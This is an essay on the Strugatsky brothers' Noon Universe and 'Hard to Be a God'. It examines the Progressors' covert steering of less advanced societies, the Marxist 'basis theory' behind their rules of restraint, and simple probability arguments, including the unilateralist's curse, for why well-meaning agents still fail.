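# The Strugatskys' Progressors and the ethics of secretly steering a less advanced society

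## The novels, the Noon Universe and the word "Progressor"

In the science fiction of the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, a Progressor is an agent from a future communist Earth who lives on a less advanced planet, disguised as a local, and works to speed up its historical development. The practice looks generous, since a society that has ended poverty is helping one that still suffers from it. But the help is secret, and the people receiving it have not asked for it. Most of the novels are about the problems this causes.

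Arkady Strugatsky (1925–1991) left besieged Leningrad in 1942, trained as a military translator of Japanese and English, served in the Far East and then worked as an editor in Moscow. Boris (1933–2012) studied stellar astronomy and worked at the Pulkovo Observatory before he began writing full time. Their first joint novel, "The Land of Crimson Clouds", came out in 1959, and five more books followed within three years. Šindelář (2011), in *Братья Стругацкие* ("The Strugatsky Brothers"), credits them with opening up a genre that had mostly offered idyllic pictures of the communist future. Readers took to them at once. Taran (2011), in *Уходящая Атлантида братьев Стругацких* ("The Vanishing Atlantis of the Strugatsky Brothers"), reports that the cosmonaut Georgy Grechko carried a copy of "Hard to Be a God" on his first flight.

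### Earth in the Noon Universe

The Noon Universe is the future that these novels share. It takes its name from "Noon: 22nd Century", a 1962 book that the brothers enlarged in 1967. The novels have no continuous plot, but characters from one book turn up in another, sometimes only in a passing remark about how they died. Šindelář counts fourteen works in the cycle, while Albanese counts about ten. Albanese's essay *È difficile essere un dio*, which shares the Italian title of "Hard to Be a God", adds that scholars and fans have never agreed on the list.

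Communism has won on this Earth. Technology has ended the need for physical labour and the shortage of natural resources, and people have given up markets and money. In the story "Moby Dick" (1962), all ten billion people are communists, and the old communist aim of plenty, with beauty of body and mind, is no longer an aim because everyone already has it. A World Council of eminent scientists, philosophers, historians and strategists makes and carries out the laws. Teachers and doctors hold 60 per cent of the seats. The Council deals mainly with questions that concern the whole galaxy and leaves local affairs to smaller planetary councils.

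From the age of five or six, children normally live in boarding schools, where specially chosen and trained Teachers bring them up. Parents may refuse without penalty, though others find this puzzling. Later, each young person goes through a long medical and psychological examination that ends in a recommendation for a particular kind of work. A mistake by the examiners is a serious offence because it can spoil a life. Šindelář notes that the brothers never describe how the schools produce such highly moral adults. The graduates include Earth's agents on other planets.

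The later books are darker. In "Beetle in the Anthill", the World Council can stop a line of research, classify an invention and order its inventor to keep quiet. KOMKON-2, the security body that also investigates possible outside interference in human affairs, enforces these decisions. The Polish historian Dziuba (2025), in *Progresorzy. Kosmiczna ekspansja komunizmu w sowieckiej fantastyce naukowej* ("Progressors: The Cosmic Expansion of Communism in Soviet Science Fiction"), regards KOMKON-2's double standards as a clear flaw in the utopia. By Šindelář's account, the Russian writer Yuri Nesterenko goes much further and calls the whole order fascist because it has a secret police, silences dissenters and restricts science. The brothers themselves often said that they would have liked to live in this world, but that it was unlikely ever to exist in that form.

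Most of the other civilizations that humans meet in this galaxy are also human or very similar. Earth interferes only with these civilizations and has only diplomatic relations with non-humanoid peoples. No civilization, including Earth's, builds an empire.

Šindelář pieces together how secret help became a profession, largely from "The Inhabited Island". Life on Earth satisfies every material need and leaves many people with little to do, so restless and often very young travellers set off to explore distant planets. He compares them to tourists, who do not get to know a foreign culture. Some of these amateur contacts end in tragedy. The Council then restricts the trips and sets up a professional service with its own rules. The service soon gives up drastic interventions for slow, unnoticed pressure with as little bloodshed as possible.

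Six works follow the practice from its first amateur attempts to Earth's fear of becoming its object.

| Work | First published | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Escape Attempt" | 1962 | Three travellers from Earth come upon a planet with a despotic government and something like concentration camps, and want to help |
| "Hard to Be a God" | 1964 | A trained historian lives under cover in a feudal kingdom, under orders not to use force |
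| "The Inhabited Island" (also "Prisoners of Power") | 1969 | A stranded young man from Earth, Maxim Kammerer, joins a revolt and collides with a professional who was already at work there |
| "The Kid from Hell" | 1974 | Earth takes a wounded young soldier home, heals him and tries to re-educate him |
| "Beetle in the Anthill" | 1979–80 | The word "Progressor" appears; KOMKON-2 hunts a Progressor who has come back to Earth without leave |
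| "The Waves Extinguish the Wind" (also "The Time Wanderers") | 1985–86 | Investigators on Earth suspect that the Wanderers, a hidden supercivilization, are doing to humanity what Progressors do to others |

These are publication dates, so they are an imperfect guide to what the brothers were thinking in a given year. Darko Suvin, a historian of science fiction, warns in *On the Strugatsky Brothers* (2022) that censorship delayed a number of their titles and forced compromises in many.

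### When the word appeared

"Beetle in the Anthill" defines a Progressor as a person from Earth whose activities aim to speed up the progress of backward humanoid civilizations. Dziuba opens his article with this definition. By the time of that novel, the Strugatskys had been writing about such people for seventeen years without a name for them.

Critics have since applied the word retroactively. Dziuba counts "Hard to Be a God" among the Progressor novels, and Gerhard (2018), in *Representation of History in the Brothers Strugatsky's Novel*, calls its hero, Rumata, and his colleagues Progressors throughout. Boris Strugatsky objected in an interview that Šindelář cites, saying that the concept was not in use in Rumata's time and that Rumata was an observer who had broken the laws and norms of observers' conduct. The brothers' working title, "The Observer", supports his account.

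The distinction is easy to exaggerate, because the observers in "Hard to Be a God" do much more than watch. They work for the Institute of Experimental History, the Earth body that places them on the planet, and Dziuba describes the doctrine they must follow, the Problem of Bloodless Influence. An observer may help persecuted scholars, advise the powerful and even secretly give material support to peasant uprisings. He may not hand over Earth's technology, reveal where he comes from or kill anyone. Albanese likewise says the observers must refrain from direct interference while they try to speed the planet's progress towards communism. So Rumata is already interfering when the novel begins. He is not permitted to change events openly or by force, and he disobeys when he does, whereas a Progressor's job is to change the society.

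### Communism for export

The idea of carrying communism to other planets predates the Strugatskys' novels. Dziuba traces it to the first years of the Soviet state, when Lenin still expected a world revolution. He distinguishes two ways of doing it in fiction. One is direct imposition, by arms or by support for a local revolution, and the other is indirect guidance of a society at a lower stage of development.

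Dziuba's earliest example, Yevgeny Zamyatin's "We" (written in 1920–21), is hostile to the idea of intervening in other societies. In the novel, a state that watches its citizens through glass walls builds a spaceship partly to bring its collectivist order to other races. The book was not published in the Soviet Union until 1988. Alexei Tolstoy's "Aelita" (1923) was much better received. In it, a Soviet engineer and a former soldier fly to Mars in a home-made rocket, and the soldier joins an uprising of Martian workers. Dziuba finds the novel very naive, not least because no official asks the engineer why he wants to go.

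Then the subject almost vanished for a quarter of a century. Under Stalin the party wanted literature about production, and by the 1940s critics expected science fiction to keep to inventions that might enter use within about fifteen years. That changed with Ivan Efremov's "Andromeda Nebula" (1957), a portrait of a communist Earth in radio contact with other civilizations, which delighted the authorities. The Soviet Union produced three times as much science fiction in the decade from 1957 as in the preceding fifteen years. The party programme of 1961, adopted under Nikita Khrushchev, promised the country communism by 1980, so a writer who showed communists bringing their system to the stars was only extending the party's own forecast.

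Sergei Snegov's "Humans as Gods", whose first two volumes came out in 1966 and 1968, is perhaps the purest example. In it, a united and prosperous humanity lights artificial suns, willingly helps nearly every intelligent race it meets, and votes by more than ninety per cent to make Earth the leading member of a federation of species. Efremov's "The Hour of the Bull" (1968) sends an expedition from Earth to a ruined planet ruled by an oligarchy. Efremov said he had extrapolated from American gangster capitalism, but readers recognised Stalin's Soviet Union, and he had trouble with the censors and the security services.

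Dziuba says the Strugatskys differ from these books because their characters have moral dilemmas and their questions get unclear answers. This was already true of "Escape Attempt" (1962), which leaves its travellers with the question of whether a group of people, however humane its intentions and however good its machines, has any right to influence the development of a whole civilization, and whether the people being influenced would stay human or turn into puppets. Šindelář regards this problem as basic to everything that followed.

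Khrushchev's successor, Leonid Brezhnev, dropped the promise of communism by a fixed date, and according to Dziuba the better Soviet writers then stopped writing about exporting it. A late example of the theme is Albert Valentinov's "Planet of the Harpies" (1977), in which scientists called "civilizers" do this work. The timing of the word "Progressor" is therefore a little odd. It reached readers in 1979–80, just before the party's original deadline for communism, when the Strugatskys scarcely wrote about communism any more.

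### The writing of "Hard to Be a God"

The novel that established the figure began as a comedy. In an afterword to the 2014 English translation, quoted in Strange Horizons, Boris recalled that the plan was for a "fun story in the spirit of The Three Musketeers". He had already told the story in his memoir "Comments on the Past" (1998–99), on which Albanese draws.

The plan dates from February 1962 and was titled "Seventh Heaven". A young historian from Earth lives on a planet much like Earth just before the great voyages of discovery. A local Columbus finds a marvellous new continent, but wild beasts make it uninhabitable. The locals ask the historian for help, and he calls in troops and tanks from Earth. The beasts then turn out to be intelligent too, and a party chief reprimands him and his colleagues. Beneath the fun, the brothers wanted to show a communist slowly turning into a petty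 bourgeois in such surroundings while the reader goes on thinking him a nice lad. Arkady pressed for a light book. Boris hesitated because he wanted room for present-day problems, and they were still arguing by letter in March 1963.

By then events were deciding the matter for them. On 1 December 1962 Khrushchev visited an exhibition of avant-garde artists in the Manege hall in Moscow and became furious. This led to a campaign for art that everyone could understand, which grew fiercer each month and targeted poets and novelists first, then science fiction writers. On 26 March 1963 the science fiction and adventure section of the Moscow writers' organisation held an enlarged meeting at which speakers attacked some authors as insufficiently communist and even as fascist. Arkady left feeling that he had come face to face with what had happened in 1937 and 1949, two years of persecution under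 Stalin. This time nobody lost their membership of the Writers' Union, and the accused could publish timid replies.

Boris remembered disgust more than fear. The brothers concluded that enemies of culture were running the country and would never be on their side. In the version that Gerhard quotes, Boris says that "for us communism is a world of freedom and creativity", whereas for the rulers it meant a population that carries out the party's instructions promptly and with pleasure. He was recalling this in the 1990s, when it was safe to say so, but a letter that the brothers sent their mother while they were writing the book supports his account. They told her that they were producing eight pages a day, faster than ever before, and that the work was interesting because they were really describing a moment of contemporary history in medieval dress.

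The brothers turned their planned musketeer adventure into "Hard to Be a God", a novel about the fate of educated people in a dark age, and finished it in June 1963. They took the title from a short story of the same year, which they renamed "Poor Cruel People". The villain, a minister who hunts down everyone who can read, was at first called Don Rebiya, a transparent anagram of Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police. Efremov advised them to change the name, and it became Don Reba. The literary journal "Moskva" rejected the manuscript, and so, according to an article in Bewildering Stories, did the state children's publishing house, Detgiz, which usually published them. The novel came out in 1964 in a collection called "Far Rainbow" and received hostile reviews in the official press.

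### The story in outline

The novel is set in Arkanar, a kingdom somewhere between late feudalism and the Renaissance, whose capital has the same name. The planet has no name in the novel, as Milenic correctly states in *The Picture of the Middle Ages in the Novel*, although Šindelář, and Gerhard in her abstract, call it Arkanar.

In a prologue on Earth, three children, Anton, Pashka and Anka, find an abandoned one-way road. Anton walks up it against the sign and comes back saying he has seen the skeleton of a fascist chained to a machine gun. Years later Anton is an observer living in Arkanar as the nobleman Don Rumata of Estor. He has fought many duels there without killing anyone. Don Reba's grey militia is murdering scholars, doctors and poets, which is more than the Institute's theory of feudal society allows for. Rumata smuggles out the few he can, while his older colleague Don Kondor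 tells him to be patient and think in centuries. As Rumata searches for a kidnapped physician, Budakh, Reba has the king poisoned and the young prince killed, and lets criminals loose on the city. He then brings in soldiers of the militant religious Holy Order, who massacre both the criminals and the grey militia. Reba has worked out that Rumata is an impostor with some inexplicable power behind him, and offers him a truce, which Rumata uses to free Budakh and get him over the border. Rumata plans to take Kira, the young woman he loves, back to Earth, but soldiers come to his house to seize her and a crossbowman shoots her through the window. He draws his swords, and by the time his colleagues have put the city to sleep with gas from the air, he has cut his way through to the palace and, it seems, killed Reba. In the epilogue Anton is recovering on Earth. Pashka, who served on the same planet,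 talks with Anka about the forbidden road and wonders whether what Anton found at the end of it had meant something.

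## The theory of history that tells the agents what to do

The orders that forbid Rumata to use force rest on a theory of history that the Institute's historians call basis theory. They use it to establish what stage a society has reached, work out what should follow, and decide from that what an observer may do. In his review of the novel for Strange Horizons (2015), Gautam Bhatia notes that the Strugatskys never identify the theory as Marxism, although its content leaves little doubt that it is Marxist.

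### From a society's stage to a rule of patience

Gerhard traces the stages to the "Communist Manifesto" of Marx and Engels. A primitive society without classes gives way to slavery, then to feudalism, capitalism and socialism, and finally to communism, which has neither classes nor a state. At each stage the way people produce things creates a ruling class and the class that will overthrow it. The theory's name probably alludes to Marxism, in which "basis" means the economic foundation of a society's laws, politics and culture.

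An observer who thinks like this can tell what stage of history a kingdom has reached from who owns the land, who works it and who is getting rich in the towns, without knowing what its king has in mind. Arkanar is easy to place as a late feudal kingdom. According to Strange Horizons, the Institute expects an absolute monarchy there next, then capitalism and eventually communism.

The rule of patience depends on a premise beyond this forecast, that each stage of history prepares the next. The forecast alone gives an observer no reason to spare a minister, because if communism will come to Arkanar whatever anyone does, killing one man cannot prevent it. The "Manifesto" illustrates the further premise with capitalism, where the bourgeoisie has to fight the aristocracy, rival sections of its own class and the bourgeoisie of other countries. In all these fights it asks the workers for help, and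 so gives them the political education that they later use against it. Without those fights, the workers would not have learned how to win their own. Applied to Arkanar, this means that its people must go through the violence of feudalism to get beyond it, and that even well-meant interference could be a disaster.

Marx's theory also gives a reason to send agents. In the preface to "Capital" (1867), he wrote that a society cannot leap over the phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". The Institute's instructions make much the same distinction. Observers may protect scholars and advise the powerful, which might bring the next stage sooner, but they may not try to skip a stage. Rumata repeats the rule to himself with some bitterness: "The gods need not hurry, they have eternity ahead" (quoted in a reader's review of the novel, thrak 2015).

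Marx and Engels were describing the history of Earth, mostly of Europe. The Institute has turned their scheme into an exact science that applies to any planet with people and covers individual politicians as well as classes. Rumata thinks the theory is weak on individuals because it specifies the motives of only the main personality types, whereas there are as many types as there are people, and any sort of person could come to power.

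Bhatia compares this with psychohistory, the science that Isaac Asimov invented for his "Foundation" stories. Psychohistorians can forecast what large populations will do, until a mutant called the Mule, whose powers nobody had imagined, proves their forecasts wrong. Don Reba, however, is just an ambitious minister with no unusual powers. If he can fall outside basis theory, the Institute should expect exceptions far more often than Asimov's scientists do.

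### Rumata's report and Don Kondor's answer

Early in the novel, Rumata tells Don Kondor that the situation in Arkanar is "not within the scope of basis theory". In the passage Gerhard quotes, Rumata says that everything has changed and that some new, systematic factor has appeared. Reba seems to be deliberately turning everything grey in the kingdom, by which Rumata means the mediocre and the resentful, against learned people. Rumata says he knows the theory, but what he sees in Arkanar is typical fascist practice.

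His case depends on the word "systematic". A theory of feudalism can account for a great deal of ordinary cruelty, but the killings in Arkanar follow a pattern. One of the Greys, Reba's militia, tells his comrades that anyone who can read, who writes verses or who knows the multiplication tables should hang. These victims have no land worth taking and no claim to the throne. Reba also accuses the kingdom's doctors of trying to poison the king, and the court has replaced its old ballads with plays praising the monarchy. Historians from Earth would recognize this combination from their twentieth century.

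Soviet doctrine treated fascism as a product of capitalism in decay, a dictatorship of finance capital, so it should be impossible in Arkanar, a feudal kingdom with no finance capital. If Rumata is right to call what he sees there fascism, it has arisen without the cause that the doctrine assigns to it.

Kondor, whose name on Earth is Alexander Vasilievich, replies, "Don't abuse terminology, Anton!" and warns that confusion over terms has dangerous consequences. The warning is serious because the Institute's whole method is classification, and the label decides what an agent does. If the murders are the ordinary savagery of the feudal stage, the forecast already includes them and Rumata has to wait, but if they are fascism, he has no forecast and no instructions. A man who watches people die every day has a strong motive to prefer the label that would let him act. Kondor also reminds him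 that they are gods on this planet and need to be wiser than the gods in the local legends. His advice to think in centuries supports the same argument, because one bad minister hardly matters over that span.

Rumata has heard all this before. He objects even to the name of the Problem of Bloodless Influence, which governs his work, because under his conditions the doctrine amounts to "scientifically justified inaction". He and Kondor fail to persuade each other.

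Their colleagues try to match Reba to a known historical figure. Strange Horizons lists the candidates as Richelieu, Necker, Tokugawa Ieyasu and Monck. All four served or built a central authority, so a minister like them would be preparing the absolute monarchy that the Institute expects, and his murders would be a sign that history was following the theory. But Richelieu was a cardinal who broke the power of the French nobles, Necker was a banker who tried to rescue the French crown's finances just before the Revolution, Ieyasu was a warlord who founded a dynasty of shoguns, and Monck was a general who brought back the English king in 1660. A category wide enough for all four would admit almost anyone, so nobody could forecast much from it. Rumata comes to suspect that Reba's motives lie outside the theory.

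### What the coup refutes

The coup shows that Rumata was closer to the truth than Kondor, but when he reported on Reba and the Greys, he did not see that the Greys were disposable. Reba uses them to kill the educated, who might have resisted the Holy Order. The Order then massacres the Greys and takes power.

In *On the Strugatsky Brothers*, Suvin compares this with the Night of the Long Knives in 1934, when Hitler had the leaders of his own storm troopers murdered. The literary scholar Elana Gomel, whom Gerhard quotes, also likens the Greys to the storm troopers and the black Order to the SS. She reads grey as self-satisfied mediocrity and black as terror. Rumata himself realises, too late for it to help, that "wherever grayness triumphs, black robes come to power".

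So the Institute's forecast was wrong. As Suvin puts it, the historians projected slow linear progress and got a regress into organised obscurantism. Kondor could still reply that one disaster does not refute a theory about centuries. The Order may be a long detour within feudalism, and Arkanar may still reach absolutism and capitalism. Nothing in the novel rules this out. But this defence makes the theory compatible with a relapse of any depth and length, so an observer cannot use it to predict what will happen in the years when he has to act.

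The coup takes away one reason for the rule that an agent should not act on a hunch, namely that things would improve by themselves in a known order. It does not refute the rule, because Rumata now knows even less than he thought about the effects of his own actions. If he had killed Reba a year earlier, the Greys might have scattered, found a worse leader, or given the Holy Order a pretext to march in at once. Basis theory was his only tool for choosing between these guesses, and nobody had used it to foresee the Order.

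Suvin argues that outsiders cannot liberate a people without introducing a new benevolent dictatorship, so the visitors from Earth are "both ethically obliged and historically powerless to act". His case for restraint would hold whether feudal societies progress, stagnate or relapse.

### How sure would an agent have to be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the rule against hunches demands. Say an agent has a theory that killing a certain minister will stop a massacre. If the theory is right, the killing saves 1,000 lives compared with waiting. If it is wrong, the killing starts a war that costs 5,000. Let p be the probability that the theory is right. The expected number of lives saved is then

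1,000p − 5,000(1 − p) = 6,000p − 5,000.

This is positive only when p is greater than 5/6 (about 83 per cent). An agent who is 70 per cent sure is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, but he should still expect a net loss of 800 lives on average. In general, the break-even probability is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain.

The Institute also has to think about more than one agent. If a hundred of them, in separate situations like this one, each acted when he felt sure, and 70 turned out to be right, together they might save 70,000 lives and cause 150,000 deaths. A ban on acting would then be reasonable, even though most of the hunches were right.

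Rumata could fairly answer that the example makes waiting look too safe. The gain from acting depends on what would happen otherwise, and basis theory led the Institute to expect gradual improvement. If a regime like the Order's would rule for decades unless the minister died, a successful killing would save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000. The break-even point would then drop to 5,000/15,000, or one third, and the agent who is 70 per cent sure should act.

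The theory's failure makes waiting look worse, so an agent needs less confidence to act, but it also gives him less reason to trust the confidence he has. Rumata cannot calculate which effect is larger, because he has little except his own impression of Reba from which to estimate p. He makes no such calculation when he finally breaks the rule.

### The one-way road

The Strugatskys gave an image of this quarrel in the prologue, with a one-way road. The young Anton, Pashka and Anka have slipped out of their boarding school with crossbows and an air rifle, pretending to be characters from Arkanar's wars. They come to a road that is not on any map, made of old concrete slabs with grass growing between them. A no-entry sign hangs from a wire across it. Anton calls the road "anisotropic", a physicist's word for things whose properties depend on direction.

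Fresh tyre marks show that a car has just come out from behind the sign. Anton is in a bad mood because he has frightened his friends in a game of William Tell, with Pashka as the boy with the apple. He insists, despite the tracks, that the car came from the other side. Then he walks under the sign. On the way home that evening, he tells the others about the chained skeleton and a ruined bridge. Pashka had followed the tyre marks in the permitted direction and helped someone mend his car.

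If the road stands for history, its traffic runs from the past to the future, and Anton walks back into the past, as he will do for a living when he grows up. Pashka makes this comparison in the epilogue, saying that one cannot go back along history and that Anton did. On this reading, the image favours Kondor, because the sign is the Institute's prohibition and the boy who kept to the rules of the road was useful to someone. Anton is also stubborn about the car, misreading the evidence because he has already decided where he wants to go. Kondor suspects him of making the same mistake in Arkanar.

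The skeleton is harder to fit into Kondor's picture. Anton walks back from the communist future and finds the remains of a machine gunner, not a knight, which places fascism in Earth's own fairly recent past. The chain suggests that the dead man was a prisoner of the side he fought for, a little like the Greys, whom their own master destroyed. Someone who had seen this as a child would be quick to recognise fascism in a feudal kingdom and slow to accept that he had merely confused his terms, but he might also see fascism where there was none.

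### Three readings of the theory's failure

Gerhard thinks the brothers wanted to disprove the Marxist theory of history and replace it with a cyclical one. She compares their view with the eternal return, an idea that the French revolutionary Louis Blanqui developed about ten years before Friedrich Nietzsche took it up in "Thus Spoke Zarathustra". According to this idea, every event must recur endlessly because time is endless and the number of possible events is limited. She finds the return on two levels of the novel, in a man from the future who has to live in the Middle Ages and in a fascist coup that happens several centuries too early. She therefore reads fascism in the novel as a name for any regime that oppresses the masses and destroys culture, and thinks it can come back at any time.

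The last point is convincing, but the eternal return adds little to it. The Arkanar coup resembles events on Earth without repeating them. A true cycle would also be as predictable as a straight line, yet Gerhard says that history in the novel is unpredictable. Her own explanation of why fascism recurs does not need circular time. Drawing on the philosopher Walter Benjamin, she argues that states use violence to preserve their law, and that they attack intellectuals to reassert themselves because intellectuals question that law. This could happen under feudalism, capitalism or socialism, but it is not inevitable.

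A monologue of Rumata's that she quotes is better evidence against her view. Long after he has told Kondor that the theory does not fit, Rumata still thinks of the educated few in Arkanar as the first signs of an "incredibly distant and inevitable future". He thinks they are a vitamin in society's organism, without which society will rot. He still believes that history leads to that future, though no longer on the theory's schedule. Even his remark about greyness and black robes is a small law of history, based on political psychology instead of economics. The image of a one-way road also fits oddly with a belief that time is a circle.

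Suvin sees a smaller failure. He thinks utopian values guide the Strugatskys' work throughout, but their sense of how much history can resist those values changes. The brothers still believe that a humane future is necessary, he argues, but they are intensely aware of the defeats since the early 1920s, when utopian hopes were at their height. He sees a conflict in the novel between ethics and history, which he thinks the brothers leave unresolved. This reading fits Rumata's monologue better than a cyclical theory does.

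Both critics have to take into account that the brothers were writing about the Soviet Union of 1963. Dmitry Volodikhin and Gennady Prashkevich, in a passage Gerhard cites with approval, read the novel's Middle Ages as a code for the roots of totalitarianism in vulgarity, ignorance and dullness. If they are right, the Strugatskys put fascism in a feudal kingdom to disguise it, and the coup is weak evidence for any general view of history. The coup still shows what happens to people who trust a theory like the Institute's when events don't follow it.

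A third reading focuses more on historians than on history. In a Russian conference paper, "The Strugatskys' Novel 'Hard to Be a God' in the Context of Russian Historiography of the 1960s", Leila Bayazitova (2025), a student at Tyumen State University, considers the novel alongside the work of Soviet medievalists. By the 1960s, Soviet scholars had encountered the ideas of the French Annales school, whose members held that what a historian finds in a source depends on his own views and assumptions.

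According to Bayazitova, the agents start from a scholarly "construct", the belief in progress and in a possible leap from one type of society to the next. She takes the word from the medievalist Aron Gurevich, who argued that earlier models of the Middle Ages suited only the upper layers of culture, while ordinary people's habits of mind lasted long after the period had officially ended. Bayazitova finds the same thing in Arkanar, where people fit new ideas and technologies into their old patterns of behaviour, and she reads the plot as the story of a historian's defeat.

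She claims that the brothers both absorbed the ideas of their time and anticipated later ones. The second claim is easier to support, since the works of Gurevich that she cites all came after the novel. But by looking at the evidence behind the forecast, she brings out a problem that Gerhard and Suvin pass over because they concentrate on the forecast itself. "Feudal" may describe Arkanar's landowners but reveal little about the shopkeepers and craftsmen who will put up with Reba or cheer him.

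The Institute's information also comes from agents living in the society they describe. Rumata wears a transmitter in a circlet on his head and takes it off or covers the lens when he sees fit. Bayazitova points out that his choices, some made from duty and some from passion, determine which events become material for history. The colleagues who tell him to trust the theory are judging Arkanar partly from a record he has edited.

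## How an agent works under cover, and why restraint fails

In the novel, the Institute has 250 agents on the planet's nine continents. Each wears a gold circlet like Rumata's, with the lens disguised as a stone, so historians on Earth see and hear whatever the agent sees and hears. An agent therefore has a duty to keep looking at things most people would turn away from.

An agent also needs a position that lets him observe the society. Don Kondor is the chief judge of a trading republic, and Pashka, Anton's friend from the prologue, is senior valet to a duke. A specialist in primitive cultures works as an epileptic sorcerer for a chief.

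### A dead man's name and a machine that makes gold

Anton took the identity of a dead nobleman, Rumata of Estor. In the cover story, Rumata is a dandy from the imperial capital, living in exile in Arkanar because of a duel over a woman. This explains his wealth and idleness. The identity also gets him close to the king, because Rumata's family has an ancient privilege of putting the right shoe on the royal foot.

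The agent posing as Rumata gets his money from Midas, a portable synthesizer he keeps in a safe in a forest hut. It turns sawdust into gold coins with a royal profile. He uses them to bribe officials, pay informers and try to buy the lives of prisoners. But the gold is purer than any local mint could make, which helps Reba see through the disguise. Reba also finds out that the real Rumata is dead.

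Penguin Random House advertises Rumata as a fighter who "is never defeated but can never kill". To win without killing, he has to be far better than his opponents. He once won a bet by cutting through a dummy in double chain mail with a single stroke. In a tavern he knocks out one officer of the Greys, then talks his friend, the enormous Baron Pampa, into letting the others leave alive. Earth supplies him with a drug against alcohol poisoning so that he can drink with the nobility and keep observing them.

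The rules were once stricter. Kondor recalls that the first agents were ordered only to observe and never to act. They could not have saved Budakh even if a mob had trampled him in front of them. Rumata's generation may help people as long as the help stays secret and bloodless. Kondor tells him not to expect visible results, since they are only preparing the soil and others will do the sowing.

Rumata causes one visible change, by accident. At his first ball in Arkanar he took an embroidered handkerchief from his cuff and dabbed his lips. By the next ball the guardsmen were wiping their faces with scraps of coloured cloth, and a month later they had whole bed sheets over their arms, the ends trailing on the floor. The episode is a joke about fashion, but it also shows how little control an agent has over what people do with the things he introduces.

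Father Kabani, a local inventor who has drunk himself half to death, is a grimmer example of the same problem. He designed barbed wire to protect cattle from wolves, and a machine for mincing meat. Reba put the wire around the mines to stop convicts escaping and took the mincer to his torture tower. The ban on handing over Earth's technology is easier to understand when even an honest local man's inventions can be misused like this.

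### What a rescue costs

Much of Rumata's work is hiding educated people or getting them out of the country. He frees the astronomer Bagir of Kissen from a dungeon and sends him abroad. He persuades the poet Tsuren to emigrate, but only after patriots have beaten Tsuren up twice. When the Greys come for an alchemist, Rumata is waiting with a black cloth over his face, and he ties them up in the cellar. He finds two fugitives teaching posts at the school where Reba trains loyal officials, and lets the headmaster assume he is helping them because of a pretty sister or daughter.

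Rumata's worst failure is the case of Tata, a court physician who had guessed that tiny creatures spread epidemics. Tata was one of the six doctors in Reba's supposed poison plot. Rumata spent thirty kilograms of gold trying to save them, lost four of his helpers and was wounded, but Tata was still hanged. The helpers were local noblemen who did not know what they were really doing. An agent can cause deaths without killing anyone himself, and these four had no chance to decide whether the cause was worth the risk.

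The disguise also makes Rumata cruel to the people he wants to protect. On a road at night he meets Kiun, a fugitive scholar who, for all Rumata knows, might be a spy. To test him, Rumata seizes him and threatens to hang him from the nearest gallows, letting go only when the terrified man calls him a traitor and tells him to go ahead. Rumata then rides back to face down a Grey patrol on Kiun's behalf. By the time he turns round, Kiun has slipped away across the fields, unsure whether Rumata was a friend or a madman.

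### Training that fades like a suntan

The agents undergo psychological conditioning before they leave Earth. They learn to watch a beating or an execution without turning their heads, to listen patiently to hopeless idiots, and to eat from dishes that dogs have licked clean. They do not use Earth's languages even in their sleep. But Rumata finds that the conditioning fades like a suntan, so he has to keep renewing it. He tells himself to grit his teeth and remember that he is a god in disguise, that the locals do not know what they are doing, and that hardly any are to blame.

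This formula keeps him patient. But he can forgive the people around him only by thinking of them as less than responsible adults, and that can easily lead him to despise them.

Kondor says that some of the weaker agents went mad from feeling powerless, and that he and his colleagues sent them home for treatment. After fifteen years on the planet, he no longer dreams of Earth. He once found a photograph of a woman among his papers and for a long time could not remember who she was. He fears most that an agent may grow into his part. He says that in each of them a noble scoundrel is fighting a communard, a citizen of communist Earth, and that everything around them helps the scoundrel.

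In the later novels, the Progressor service tries to manage these risks by selecting its recruits, conditioning them before a mission and reversing the conditioning afterwards so that they can live among gentle people again. Selection can go badly wrong. Lev Abalkin, the runaway Progressor of "Beetle in the Anthill", wanted to work with animals, but Earth's officials sent him to train as a Progressor. By reversing the conditioning, the service also admits that conditioning turns people into something Earth does not want at home.

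### Three agents who could not wait

Kondor calls the enthusiasts who want quick results "sprinters". Rumata remembers three.

Stefan Orlovsky commanded a company of the emperor's crossbowmen under the name Don Kapada. About ten years before the story begins, he was on duty at the public torture of eighteen women accused of witchcraft. He ordered his men to shoot the executioners, cut down a judge and two bailiffs himself, and died on the spears of the palace guard. As he died, he shouted that the people in the crowd were human beings and should fight back, but few heard him over the roar for the women to burn.

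At almost the same time, in the other hemisphere, Karl Rosenblum was living as a wool merchant called Pani-Pa. He was one of Earth's leading authorities on the peasant wars in Germany and France. He raised a peasant revolt and took two cities by storm, and when he tried to stop his followers from looting, somebody shot him in the back of the head with an arrow. He was still alive when a helicopter came for him, but he could not speak. He looked at his colleagues with guilt and bewilderment, and tears ran from his large blue eyes.

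Jeremy Tafnat, a specialist in the history of land reform, became a tyrant's confidant and then overthrew him in a palace coup. For two months he tried to introduce a golden age. He ignored furious questions from Earth and from neighbouring rulers, acquired a reputation as a madman and survived eight attempts on his life. An emergency team from the Institute then kidnapped him and took him by submarine to a base near the South Pole.

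These men failed despite what they knew. Orlovsky appealed to a sense of humanity that the crowd did not share. Rosenblum must have known better than almost anyone what peasant armies do in captured cities, but he could not control the people he had armed. Tafnat had studied reforms of the kind he wanted to carry out, but when he had the throne, apparently nobody wanted his golden age. The literary scholar Darya Ponomareva (2018), in *Всемогущее бессилие дона Руматы* ("The Omnipotent Powerlessness of Don Rumata"), thinks the Institute was recklessly optimistic to carry on after so many failures.

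### Why 250 careful agents are not careful enough

Even if these were rare exceptions, as the Institute could reply, a very small risk of failure in each agent adds up across many agents. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a general form of this problem. They imagine a group of people who all want to serve the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. If it is harmful, one person who overestimates its value is enough to bring about the harm.

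One of their examples is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is simple. Let p be the probability that any one agent wrongly decides to act, and let N be the number of agents. The probability that a particular agent holds back is 1 − p. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So the probability that at least one acts is

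P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that each of the Institute's 250 agents has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly intervening at some point in his service. The probability that at least one of them will do so is then 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent. To get this below 10 per cent, the Institute would need agents with a failure rate of about 1 in 2,400, and it is hard to imagine an examination that could identify them.

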